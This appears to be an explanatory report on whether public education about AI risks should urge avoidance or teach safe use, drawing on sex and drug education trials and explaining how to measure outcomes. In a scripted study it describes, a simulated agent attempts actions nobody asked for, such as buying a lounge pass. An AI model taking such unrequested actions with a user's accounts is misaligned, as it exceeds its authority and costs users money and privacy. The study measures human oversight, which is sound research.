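# Avoidance Messages and Skill Building in Public Education about AI Risks

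## The choice between telling people to avoid AI and teaching them to use it safely

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, sound or video on request. People who use it can believe wrong answers, hand over private information, come to depend on a chatbot when they are in distress, or skip work they would have learned from. People who never use it can still receive faked photographs or cloned voices. Schools and governments that want to protect the public through education can tell people to avoid the technology, teach them to use it safely, or do both. Sex and drug educators have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have tested both approaches in large trials, so teachers often bring up those subjects when they argue about chatbots.

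### The approaches and their names

An avoidance message is teaching or publicity meant to keep people from using something, either at all or for now. *AI in the Classroom Is Often Harmful* (Kohn, 2025) offered American teachers an example, a classroom sign declaring the school "certified AI-free". Most are less formal. *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs* (Nurenberg, 2026) describes teachers who beg students not to surrender their thinking to bots and then keep teaching as though AI did not exist.

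In skill building, people practise what to do in a risky situation, including how to refuse. Nurenberg's high-school English students check chatbot summaries of a novel for omissions and mistakes. They also reword a search on a political subject to see how the answer's slant changes. These exercises aim to build AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use, check and refuse them sensibly.

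A harm reduction program succeeds if injuries and losses fall, whether or not use does. The idea comes from public health, where needle exchanges give drug users clean needles to reduce infections. In *Prohibition Didn’t Stop Alcohol Use. Will It Work With AI?*, Aniefuna (2025) applies it to schools, proposing that teachers and pupils say openly when they have used AI and try the tools together in small pilots, and that schools stop relying on blocked websites.

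The term "comprehensive programme" comes from sex education, where it means one that recommends waiting or abstaining and also teaches protection for those who do not. KFF's *Sex Education Programs*, an overview from an American health-policy organisation, contrasts it with "sexual risk avoidance" programmes, which stress abstaining from sex outside marriage. Stinton (2026), a teacher who writes for the Honolulu news site Civil Beat, wants something similar for AI, with lessons on the pitfalls from teachers who believe the best outcome is not using it at all.

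An access restriction is a rule or technical block that limits who can use a product, unlike a message asking people not to use it. In September 2026 New York City's public schools blocked AI for roughly 600,000 pupils up to 8th grade, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

Few real proposals rely only on avoidance or only on teaching safe use. New York still permits specific uses in high school. Kohn is hostile to chatbots but wants students to analyse them critically. In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI*, Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) would bar students from using the tools for essays, homework help and coding projects until researchers know the effects, but would exempt classes about AI itself. Stinton calls his plan harm reduction, although a harm reduction programme such as a needle exchange can succeed even if no client gives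 up drugs.

Sex education classes also don't always match their labels. Education Week (2000) reported on a Kaiser Family Foundation study of what teachers covered. Some classes labelled abstinence-only included practical information about birth control, and many labelled "comprehensive" left practical details out. Anyone choosing between AI programmes would do well to read the lesson plans, since the label is a poor guide to what is taught.

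### How many people already use it

People who have not started using AI can follow an avoidance message by waiting, but people who already use it would have to stop, which is probably harder. The case for avoidance or for teaching safe use therefore depends partly on how many people have started using AI, and at what age.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) provides the newest American figures for children, from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, as had 73% of 13-year-olds. Among adults, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans found that 49% use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported similar levels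 for children in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) and for adults in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026).

| Group | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US, 9 to 12 | nearly half (ever) | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 13 to 17 | 77% (ever, in free time) | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US, 18 to 29 | 66% | Gottfried and colleagues |
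| US, 30 to 49 | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US, 50 to 64 | 42% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US, 65 and over | 23% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| UK, 8 to 17 | 56% | Ofcom |
| UK, 16 to 24 | 79% | Ofcom |
| UK, all adults | 54% | Ofcom |

The "ever used" figures make regular AI use look a little more common than it is. Only 47% of American teenagers and 26% of those aged 9 to 12 use AI every week. But the teenage figure in the table covers only free time. When the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

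The surveys differ widely on how many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, the use that worries people most. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found in autumn 2025 that 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds used them both for schoolwork and as companions or in low moments. Some of the gap may be due to the time between the surveys, but wording probably explains more of it. JED's category includes pupils who turn to a chatbot when they feel "overwhelmed", which might include a pupil overwhelmed by homework. Until researchers resolve this, a school that wants to tell teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support or companionship cannot know whether most of them already do so.

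Six in ten adults who do not use chatbots give lack of interest as a major reason, and roughly seven in ten think they are unlikely to start within a year, so they hardly need to be told to stay away. Teenagers who use AI are often less skilled than they think. When Ofcom's researchers showed an AI-generated image to teenagers who felt confident they could recognise one, a quarter failed to identify it.

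### Who makes the comparison, and what they conclude

Nurenberg treats it as common knowledge that "just say no" failed for both drugs and teenage sex, and he expects it to fail for AI. He thinks that policing is impossible and that lecturing students on the value of hard thinking achieves little because they learn by doing. He adds that teaching fire safety does not make a teacher an ally of arsonists. The blog post *AI is the New Sex Education* (mahlenaspeaks, 2025) makes the comparison with abstinence teaching most directly and reaches the same conclusion.

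Aniefuna, who works for the education news organisation EdSurge, reached the same conclusion on more practical grounds. In autumn 2024, EdSurge researchers talked with 17 teachers and asked some of them to plan lessons using AI. Several found that their schools had blocked the main chatbot sites, but they soon worked around the blocks. Aniefuna points out that children do the same, sometimes better. A pupil who meets a block at school can open the same site on a phone at home, where no teacher is present to explain anything. The digital-rights group EFF adds that school bans are unfair because they really stop only pupils with no device or connection at home.

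The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Seventeen teachers gave their opinions, nobody measured what pupils did, and Aniefuna leaves testing harm reduction in schools to future research. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Meta's founder and his wife, supports the series, though EdSurge keeps editorial control.

Mike Kentz, a writing teacher who also runs an AI education company, goes furthest in arguing for exposure. In The Hechinger Report, he compares AI to heroin and monitored classroom use to a vaccine. He feared he would get his students hooked when he had them question chatbots playing fictional characters, but when he offered to repeat the exercise months later, they told him it was old news.

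Stinton also uses the drug comparison, but with almost none of the enthusiasm. He thinks the benefits of AI in school are frivolous and dismisses the fear that pupils without practice will fall behind, because companies design chatbots to need no training. He proposes a needle-exchange model out of resignation. He thinks people will use AI even though it is bad for them on the whole, and that teachers can at least limit the damage. He reports that his students already know AI makes things up and accept the risk to avoid work they don't want to do. If he is right about them, lessons on AI's flaws will not change their behavior much.

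Leon Furze's *Alcohol Free AI* treats alcohol as the closest comparison to AI. He imagines a teacher giving 15-year-olds alcohol-free beer so that they can learn to drink responsibly, and says schools do much the same when they offer pupils a "safe" chatbot. His example is NSWEduChat, which the New South Wales education department was then testing in 16 schools. He credits the department's safeguards but doubts they can last, because the chatbot runs on another company's model and a change to that model can undo them. Furze still rejects bans as impractical. He wants pupils to learn why the technology is unsafe and how to use it anyway. His analogy also partly supports restrictions, since countries deal with teenage drinking through age limits as well as health classes. He concedes that nobody yet knows where AI belongs on the scale between driving a car and taking hard drugs.

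Campaigners who want generative AI out of schools tend to cite a different precedent, the mobile phone, which schools allowed for years before banning. In April 2026, the child-advocacy group Fairplay and more than 250 organisations and experts called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI products (Fairplay, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that researchers would use the time to check whether the products are safe, effective and legal, and that the coalition wants a permanent ban on any that fail safety tests. The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, moved in the same direction a month later (Sparks, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, 2026).

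Their best argument is that using AI can keep students from learning. Pupils learn to write by writing, for example, and a chatbot does the writing for them. Friedler, who teaches computer science, describes third-year students who had relied on AI coding tools in their introductory courses and then didn't know how to begin a program on their own. Kohn cites a 2024 study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT as a maths tutor did better at first but later did worse than students who had gone without it. This can happen even when nobody misuses the tool. Fairplay and its allies therefore put the burden of proof on the companies that sell it, and see no reason for children to use an untested product in the meantime. Anne Lutz Fernandez objects more bluntly to lessons in "responsible" use, arguing that companies and governments use AI recklessly, so it is odd to expect better of children.

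Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm comes from using AI carelessly or from using it at all. Skill building could help a pupil who copies a false quotation from a chatbot into an essay. It is much less clear how it would help a pupil who checks every quotation but lets the chatbot write the essay. Evidence from sex and drug education may apply better to one of these cases than to the other. The two sides also disagree about how using a chatbot in class affects children. Nurenberg has watched his students lose their awe of it, while Stinton fears that younger pupils will forget the warnings and remember only that AI is the first place to go for answers.

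### How to read a trial

Kentz's lesson may have ended his students' interest in character chatbots, or the novelty may have worn off, as it might have among students who never had the lesson. To tell which, researchers need a control group of comparable people who get no lesson, or the usual one, and are measured in the same way. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the lesson, so that the keener or more cautious students do not end up mostly in one group. Researchers in schools often randomise whole classes or schools, because pupils talk to each other. This makes the results less precise. Pupils in the same school resemble one another, so a trial with 1,000 pupils in ten schools yields less information than one that assigns 1,000 pupils individually.

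An invented example helps with the numbers. Researchers teach 100 pupils to spot scam messages written by AI, leave another 100 as a control group, and later send everyone a harmless fake scam. Twenty of the taught pupils give away a password, against thirty of the others. The plainest summary is a difference of 10 percentage points, but many researchers report an odds ratio. The odds in each group are the number who did the thing divided by the number who did not:

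- taught pupils: 20 / 80 = 0.25
- control group: 30 / 70 = 0.43
- odds ratio: 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that the taught pupils showed the behaviour less often. An odds ratio of 0.58 corresponds here to a fall in risk of a third, from 30% to 20%, though it is easily misread as a fall of 42%. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios when a behaviour is rare, but the two differ more as it becomes more common.

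A confidence interval shows how much of that gap could be due to luck. Researchers conventionally use a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval is roughly 0.30 to 1.12. Because it includes 1, the lesson may have had no effect, or even done slight harm. With 1,000 pupils in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 0.47 to 0.72, and "no effect" would no longer be plausible. The margin of error in an opinion poll is the same idea. McClain and colleagues report a margin of 3.3 points, so their 54% for schoolwork means somewhere between about 51% and 57%.

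When outcomes are measured as scores, researchers use an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If taught pupils average 65 on a quiz, the control group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average taught pupil scores higher than about 58% of the control group when the effect size is 0.2, and higher than about 79% when it is 0.8.

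In a meta-analysis, researchers combine the results of many trials into one average, giving more weight to the precise trials, which are mostly the large ones. This lets them detect effects too small for any single trial to show. They cannot correct the flaws in badly run trials this way, and if other researchers did not publish disappointing results, the average will be too favourable. A programme that works and one that backfires can also average out to no effect, so the spread of results deserves as much attention as the average.

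## Naming the behaviour to change and how to measure it

Researchers can only test a programme against something they can count. They can't count "AI risk", so they first need to name the behaviour that gets people into trouble. Anyone choosing a programme should also do this before reading lesson plans, because whether an avoidance message could help depends largely on the behaviour. Persuading people not to use AI would protect them if they come to harm only through their own use of it, but not if the harm comes from what other people do with it.

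### Six target behaviours

Most worries about generative AI and the public concern the behaviours in this table. An AI agent is software that acts on a person's behalf, for example by sending emails or buying things.

| Behaviour | Possible measure | Would not using AI remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers | Share of wrong AI answers accepted, with share of right ones rejected | Mostly |
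| Handing over work one is meant to learn from | Score on the same skill with AI switched off | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | Hours of use, and whom the person turned to when last upset | Yes |
| Disclosing private data | Personal details given to an AI system that did not need them | In part |
| Giving an AI agent too much access | Share of unneeded actions approved, with share of needed ones completed | Yes, for one's own accounts |
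| Falling for AI-made scams or fakes | Response to a harmless fake scam, or skill at telling fakes from the real thing | No |

Accepting wrong answers is the easiest of these behaviours to measure, because a researcher can plant the errors in advance. People who never use a chatbot largely avoid the problem, though AI-written answers still reach them through search results and other people's emails.

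When pupils hand work over to AI, a teacher can learn very little from the finished essay about what they learned. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend testing a person's own understanding with the AI switched off. The maths study that Kohn cites shows why, since the students with ChatGPT looked better until they had to work without it. Easier measures use the text itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores scores based on how closely a piece of writing resembles what the AI suggested. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, compared university students' prompts with the quiz questions they were working on, across 315 conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts were mostly unlike the questions, which the researchers took as a sign that few students were just pasting in the task. This is weak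 reassurance, because a student can reword a question and still leave all the thinking to the chatbot.

Emotional dependence is harder to measure. Hours of use are easy to log but don't establish dependence, since a teenager can chat to a companion bot for an hour a day and be fine. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording, as the conflicting figures for emotional support suggest. A narrow question about a recent event is probably more reliable, such as "The last time you felt really low, who or what did you turn to first?" The pupils to worry about are those who name a chatbot and can't name a person they would have gone to instead. Staying away from companion chatbots would remove this risk, so it is one of the better behaviours to promote with an avoidance message.

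To measure disclosure, a researcher could give pupils a letter full of personal details, ask them to get a chatbot's help with a reply, and count the details they paste in needlessly. Avoiding chatbots only partly protects people, since a friend or employer can still type someone else's details into one. Agents increase the risk because they can fetch the data themselves. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) includes a user study in which people granted more access than the task required, which is also an old problem with phone apps.

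*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best measure of agent access so far. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Among the 34 people whom the agent asked about every action, 94% of the required actions went through, but so did 40% of the unrequested ones. Twelve of the 34 let the agent read their recent bank transactions, and 12 let it read private messages. Yan reports both percentages because anyone could block all the unrequested actions by refusing everything.

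The 40% figure slightly overstates the problem. Thirty of the 34 let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the figure drops to 32%.

Company logs can measure behaviour in real use, though more crudely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from its programming agent. One of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated requests without looking at them closely. But Anthropic says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% is not an error rate. The company published the figure to explain why its agent would now ask less often.

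Scams and fakes differ from the rest because the victim may never have used AI. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint. The scammers cloned voices and generated fake profiles and identity documents. Older people lose the most to online crime in general. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Few older people use chatbots, so a campaign telling them to avoid AI would change little, and scammers could still call them using a clone of a grandchild's voice.

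Researchers can measure this behaviour by sending a harmless fake scam and seeing who responds, or by asking people to sort a mix of fake and genuine items. They should also count the genuine items people reject, because someone who hangs up on every caller is safe from cloned voices but will miss a real fraud warning from the bank.

### Why knowledge and attitudes are poor stand-ins

Measuring behaviour takes more effort than a questionnaire, so many evaluators measure something easier instead, usually what people know about AI, how they feel about it, or how good they think they are at using it. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which test performance. They point out that knowing chatbots make things up is not the same as catching a made-up claim in one's own work under time pressure. Stinton's students still used the chatbot despite having this knowledge.

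People are also poor judges of their own skill. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a French school study, found that pupils' self-ratings did not predict how they behaved with a chatbot. Yan's participants who wrote general rules for the agent in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who decided case by case, yet they felt just as much in control.

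Attitudes could still be worth measuring if they changed first and behaviour followed. Many prevention programmes assume that pupils who come to think worse of drinking will then drink less. Percy, Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the temporal relationship between alcohol-related attitudes and heavy episodic drinking*, tested this assumption with data on 12,738 pupils from 105 schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland. The schools were in a randomised trial of an alcohol programme, and the trial's main analysis found that the programme reduced heavy drinking. Pupils were about 12 at the start and filled in questionnaires four times over 33 months. Six questions covered attitudes, such as whether it is OK for young people to drink if they do it safely. Heavy drinking meant drinking at least six British units of alcohol for boys, or four and a half for girls, on at least one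 occasion in the past 30 days.

Pupils who approve of drinking tend to drink more, but comparing pupils with each other cannot show whether the approval or the drinking came first. Percy and colleagues therefore separated each pupil's usual level from changes around it. This let them test whether a pupil who thought better of alcohol than usual in one survey was more likely to be drinking heavily by the next, and whether a pupil who had been drinking heavily later thought better of alcohol. The numbers below are standardised, so 0 means no link and larger numbers mean a stronger one.

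| Surveys | Heavy drinking to later attitudes | Attitudes to later heavy drinking |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.01 (could be chance) |
| Second to third | 0.13 | 0.00 (could be chance) |
| Third to fourth | 0.23 | −0.02 (could be chance) |

Attitudes never predicted heavy drinking, but from the second survey on, heavy drinking predicted more favourable attitudes. Percy and colleagues think that pupils who start drinking heavily adjust their opinions to fit, which is easier than giving up the drinking. Between the second and fourth surveys, the share of pupils drinking heavily rose from 9% to 21%, while the average attitude score hardly moved. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would have missed this increase.

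The analysis does not prove that attitudes never matter, because it did not assign them at random. Surveys nine to twelve months apart also would not detect a change in attitude a week before a party. The attitude scores were unstable too: a pupil's departure from his or her usual attitude in one survey barely predicted the departure in the next (0.07 to 0.16, against 0.30 to 0.39 for drinking). Such a noisy measure is unlikely to predict much a year ahead, which is also a reason not to judge a programme by it. Percy and colleagues add that earlier studies had looked for evidence that programmes affect drinking by changing attitudes, and had not found it.

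Evaluators can reasonably keep a short knowledge quiz to check that teachers delivered the lesson and pupils followed it. They shouldn't treat a good result as evidence that anyone is safer.

### Scoring reliance on AI advice

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A trial has to count them separately, because a lesson can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

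In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer questions alone, then again after seeing a chatbot's advice. Some questions were logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and others asked how many beans were in a jar. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad. They scored only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, since someone who already agrees with the chatbot has no decision to make.

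Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, used a simpler format. They showed Estonian pupils a puzzle with ChatGPT's answer and asked whether they would use it. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Because pupils didn't first give their own answer, a pupil who would have made the same mistake alone also counts as over-reliant. Bo and colleagues argue that this format exaggerates over-reliance because people have less reason to think the question through. Zheng and colleagues note, however, that students often go to the chatbot before they have an answer of their own. The simple format is probably closer to homework, but the two-step format better isolates the chatbot's influence. Percentages from the two formats should not be compared.

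Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The false-alarm rate is therefore over-reliance, and under-reliance is 100% minus the hit rate. A score called *d'* ("d-prime") measures how well people tell right advice from wrong:

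*d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A *d'* of 0 means that people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. Suppose that a school tries out two lessons, one urging pupils to distrust chatbots and one having them practise checking answers, and then gives everybody equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers:

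| Invented results | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 70% | 52% | 59% | 0.47 |
| Lesson in distrust | 60% | 42% | 59% | 0.46 |
| Lesson in checking | 70% | 42% | 64% | 0.73 |

Both lessons cut over-reliance by 10 points, but pupils who had the lesson in distrust also rejected 10 points more of the right answers. They became warier of all answers without getting better at spotting mistakes. In a trial that measured only over-reliance, the two lessons would look equally good. Researchers call a general tendency to accept or reject advice "response bias" and can calculate it from the rates of over-reliance and of rejecting right answers.

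Real experiments have produced results like those in the middle row. According to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people increasingly unreliable AI advice on sorting images and found that calls for scepticism tended to make performance worse. Bo and colleagues tried three ways of making people more careful, which mostly lowered reliance on both good and bad advice. A plain reminder to verify the answer improved people's judgement on the logic problems, but not on the bean task.

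The 59% for the lesson in distrust depends on half of the AI's answers being wrong, but current chatbots do much better than that on most school questions. If 90% of the answers were right and pupils behaved as in the table, the share of correct decisions would be 68% with no lesson, 60% after the lesson in distrust and 69% after the lesson in checking. The lesson in distrust would then do clear harm, and the lesson in checking would barely help. However, the number of correct decisions isn't always the right measure. Accepting one wrong answer about a medicine dose can do more harm than rejecting many right answers, and a pupil who rejects a right answer and then works it out alone has lost nothing.

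The more common error varies with the setting. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and members of the public looking for deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a *d'* of about 0.43, with a strong bias towards rejecting advice. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so these people would have done better by trusting it somewhat more.

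Some practical details can spoil a test of this kind:

- *Too many wrong answers.* In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. This is a good way to show that people follow bad advice, but in such a test someone who refuses all advice looks like an expert.
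- *No way to say "I don't know".* In the same experiment, the share of people willing to admit ignorance fell from 44% to 3% when they had AI advice. A test that forces a choice would miss this.
- *Too few wrong answers.* If pupils use a live chatbot that gets everything right, those who paste in the question and copy the reply will score well, and the test measures the chatbot. Peh and colleagues advise running the AI alone on every question first, and again whenever the model changes.
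- *Perfect scores.* At 0% or 100%, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, gives the usual remedy: add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown. A pupil who accepts four right answers out of four then scores 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

### How many pupils a trial needs

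Puppart and Aru's pupils accepted 52% of the wrong answers. Suppose that a school authority wants to know whether a lesson can bring this down to 42%. Researchers have to decide beforehand how sure they want to be. The usual choice is a significance level of 5%, which means that if the lesson did nothing, they would have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. They also usually choose 80% power, which means that if the lesson really did bring the rate down to 42%, they would have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the bell curve these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the calculation for each arm (each of the groups in the trial) is:

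(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.52 − 0.42)² ≈ 390 pupils

The second bracket reflects how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The last bracket is the difference the researchers hope to find, and because the formula squares it, detecting a small effect takes a very large sample. Detecting a fall from 52% to 47% would take nearly 1,600 pupils per arm.

The 390 would be enough if chance assigned each pupil separately. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more, depending on how alike classmates are. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in results lies between classes and 95% between pupils in the same class. It sounds negligible, but it adds up over a whole class. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

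1 + (class size − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

Multiplying 390 by 2.2 gives about 860 pupils, or 35 classes, per arm, so the whole trial needs 70 classes. For comparison, Clerc and colleagues analysed results from 116 pupils, and Puppart and Aru from 36.

Adding classes helps more than adding pupils to the same classes. If the researchers tested only 10 pupils per class, they would need 57 classes in each arm but only about 570 pupils. The 0.05 is also a guess until somebody measures it for this behaviour. At 0.10, each arm would need more than 50 full classes. Testing every pupil on several wrong answers makes each score more reliable and somewhat reduces the sample needed, but it doesn't reduce the differences between classes.

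### Follow-up, drop-out and honest answers

Puppart and Aru tested pupils straight after they read a short text about ChatGPT, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days after their workshop. Tests this soon can show whether pupils are able to do something, but not whether they will still be doing it next term. For behaviours that become common with age, a short trial may also end before there is much to prevent. A year into the alcohol trial, only 9% of pupils were drinking heavily. Unlike alcohol, AI also changes during a trial, so after three years pupils may be using something very different from what the lesson described. Testing within a few weeks and again after a full school year, with fresh examples of AI errors the second time, seems a sensible compromise.

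Trials lose more pupils the longer the follow-up lasts. The alcohol trial had lost 18% of its pupils by the last survey. At that rate, researchers would need to start with about 1,050 pupils per arm, or 42 classes, to end up with 860. This estimate is slightly cautious, since smaller classes also reduce the design effect. Recruiting more pupils doesn't correct for differences between those who leave and those who stay. Among pupils who had already drunk alcohol at the start, 25% had left by the end. An AI trial could similarly lose its heaviest chatbot users, which would make the behaviour seem rarer than it is.

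Uneven losses between the arms are worse. Clerc and colleagues had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but were absent on test day. If these were the less conscientious pupils, the workshop group would have looked better even if the workshop had taught them nothing. Researchers should report losses for each arm and try to test the absentees later. They should also analyse everyone in their randomly assigned group, including those who missed the lesson.

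Questionnaires about behaviour have another weakness when one group has just had a lesson against that behaviour. Pupils who have heard that using AI is shameful may use it as much as before but stop admitting it. The control group has no such reason to hide its use, so an avoidance programme could appear to work only because it made pupils less honest. Planted errors, fake scams and tests with the AI switched off largely avoid this problem. Logs also help, but a school's logs don't cover pupils' own phones, and reading children's chats is intrusive enough that Clerc and colleagues chose not to collect them.

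For behaviour that happens in private, such as confiding in a companion chatbot, researchers will still have to ask people what they do. Pupils in Percy and colleagues' study answered under exam-like conditions, with pictures of the bottles and cans that added up to heavy drinking. Researchers studying chatbots could similarly use anonymous forms, a fixed period such as the past 30 days, and screenshots showing what counts as the behaviour.

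## What abstinence and comprehensive sex education did to behaviour

Sex educators also have to ask people about private behaviour, and in a few large trials researchers have checked the effects with blood tests, urine tests or medical records. They have tested courses that only tell teenagers to wait and courses that also teach protection, and two trials tested both.

### The federal abstinence programme

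In 1996, the US Congress wrote an avoidance message into law. Title V, Section 510 of that year's welfare reform act provided $50 million a year for abstinence education, starting in 1998. States had to add $3 for every $4 they received, which brought the total to $87.5 million a year. HHS's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (2007), a report for the US health department, lists the eight points that every funded programme had to follow:

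- A: its exclusive purpose is to teach the benefits of abstaining from sex
- B: abstinence outside marriage is the expected standard for all school-age children
- C: abstinence is the only certain way to avoid pregnancy outside marriage and sexually transmitted infections (STIs)
- D: the expected standard for sex is a faithful relationship within marriage
- E: sex outside marriage is likely to do psychological and physical harm
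- F: having children outside marriage is likely to harm the child, the parents and society
- G: how to reject sexual advances, and how alcohol and drugs make people more vulnerable to them
- H: the importance of being self-sufficient before having sex

Of the eight points in the federal definition of abstinence education, only point G, which includes teaching young people how to reject sexual advances, involves much skill building. *More comprehensive sex education reduced teen births* (Mark and Wu, 2022) reports that providers could discuss contraception only to stress how often it fails.

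Congress ordered a scientific evaluation in 1997. Christopher Trenholm and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica studied four programmes, each offering more than 50 hours of teaching. In Powhatan, Virginia, pupils started in 8th grade and took compulsory classes over three years. In Clarksdale, Mississippi, 5th-graders had a weekly class for two years. High-risk girls in Miami took a daily class for a year, and children in Milwaukee could come after school every day for up to four years. Children were randomly assigned to a programme or to a control group, which had whatever health and sex education was already available.

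The researchers surveyed 2,057 of these young people four to six years after they joined the study, when their average age was about 16 and a half. Of these, 1,209 were in the programme group and 848 were in the control group.

| Outcome | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Never had sex | about half | about half |
| No sex in the past 12 months | 56% | 55% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had it | 14.9 | 14.9 |
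| Had sex in the past 12 months, always with a condom | 23% | 23% |
| Had sex in the past 12 months, sometimes with a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Had sex in the past 12 months, never with a condom | 4% | 4% |
| Three or more partners so far | about a quarter | about a quarter |

These results show no clear difference between the programme and control groups, though a small one could exist. Judging roughly from the size of the groups, the figures for the past 12 months are compatible with anything from a 3-percentage-point fall in abstinence to a 5-point rise. A single programme could also have done better than the average. In Miami, 48% of the programme group had abstained for the past year, compared with 43% of the control group, but with only 480 girls, that gap could easily be due to chance.

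The same trial's first-year results were more hopeful. Maynard, Devaney and colleagues (2005), in *First-Year Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, reported on 2,310 pupils. Those in the programmes supported abstinence more than the control group did, though it was less clear whether they expected to abstain themselves. As with the attitudes to alcohol that Percy and colleagues measured, the pupils' more favourable opinions did not change their behaviour.

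Friends may be part of the reason. HHS found that teenagers whose friends supported abstinence were more likely to remain abstinent. Nearly all the children had such friends at the start of the study, but four years later only two of the typical participant's five closest friends supported abstinence. Most Title V programmes ended before high school, just as this support was declining.

The programmes did have a lasting effect on what pupils believed about condoms. In the final survey, 21% of the programme group wrongly said that condoms never prevent HIV, against 17% of the control group. The gap in this false belief was wider for chlamydia and gonorrhoea (20% against 14%) and for herpes and human papillomavirus (23% against 15%). Programme pupils were slightly better, however, at recognising which diseases are sexually transmitted. The trial found no sign of the increase in unprotected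 sex that critics of abstinence teaching had feared. But about half the participants had not yet had sex, so a false belief about condoms could still harm some of them later.

The trial shows that these four programmes added little or nothing to ordinary schooling. It can't show that a comprehensive programme would have done better, because the control group didn't get one.

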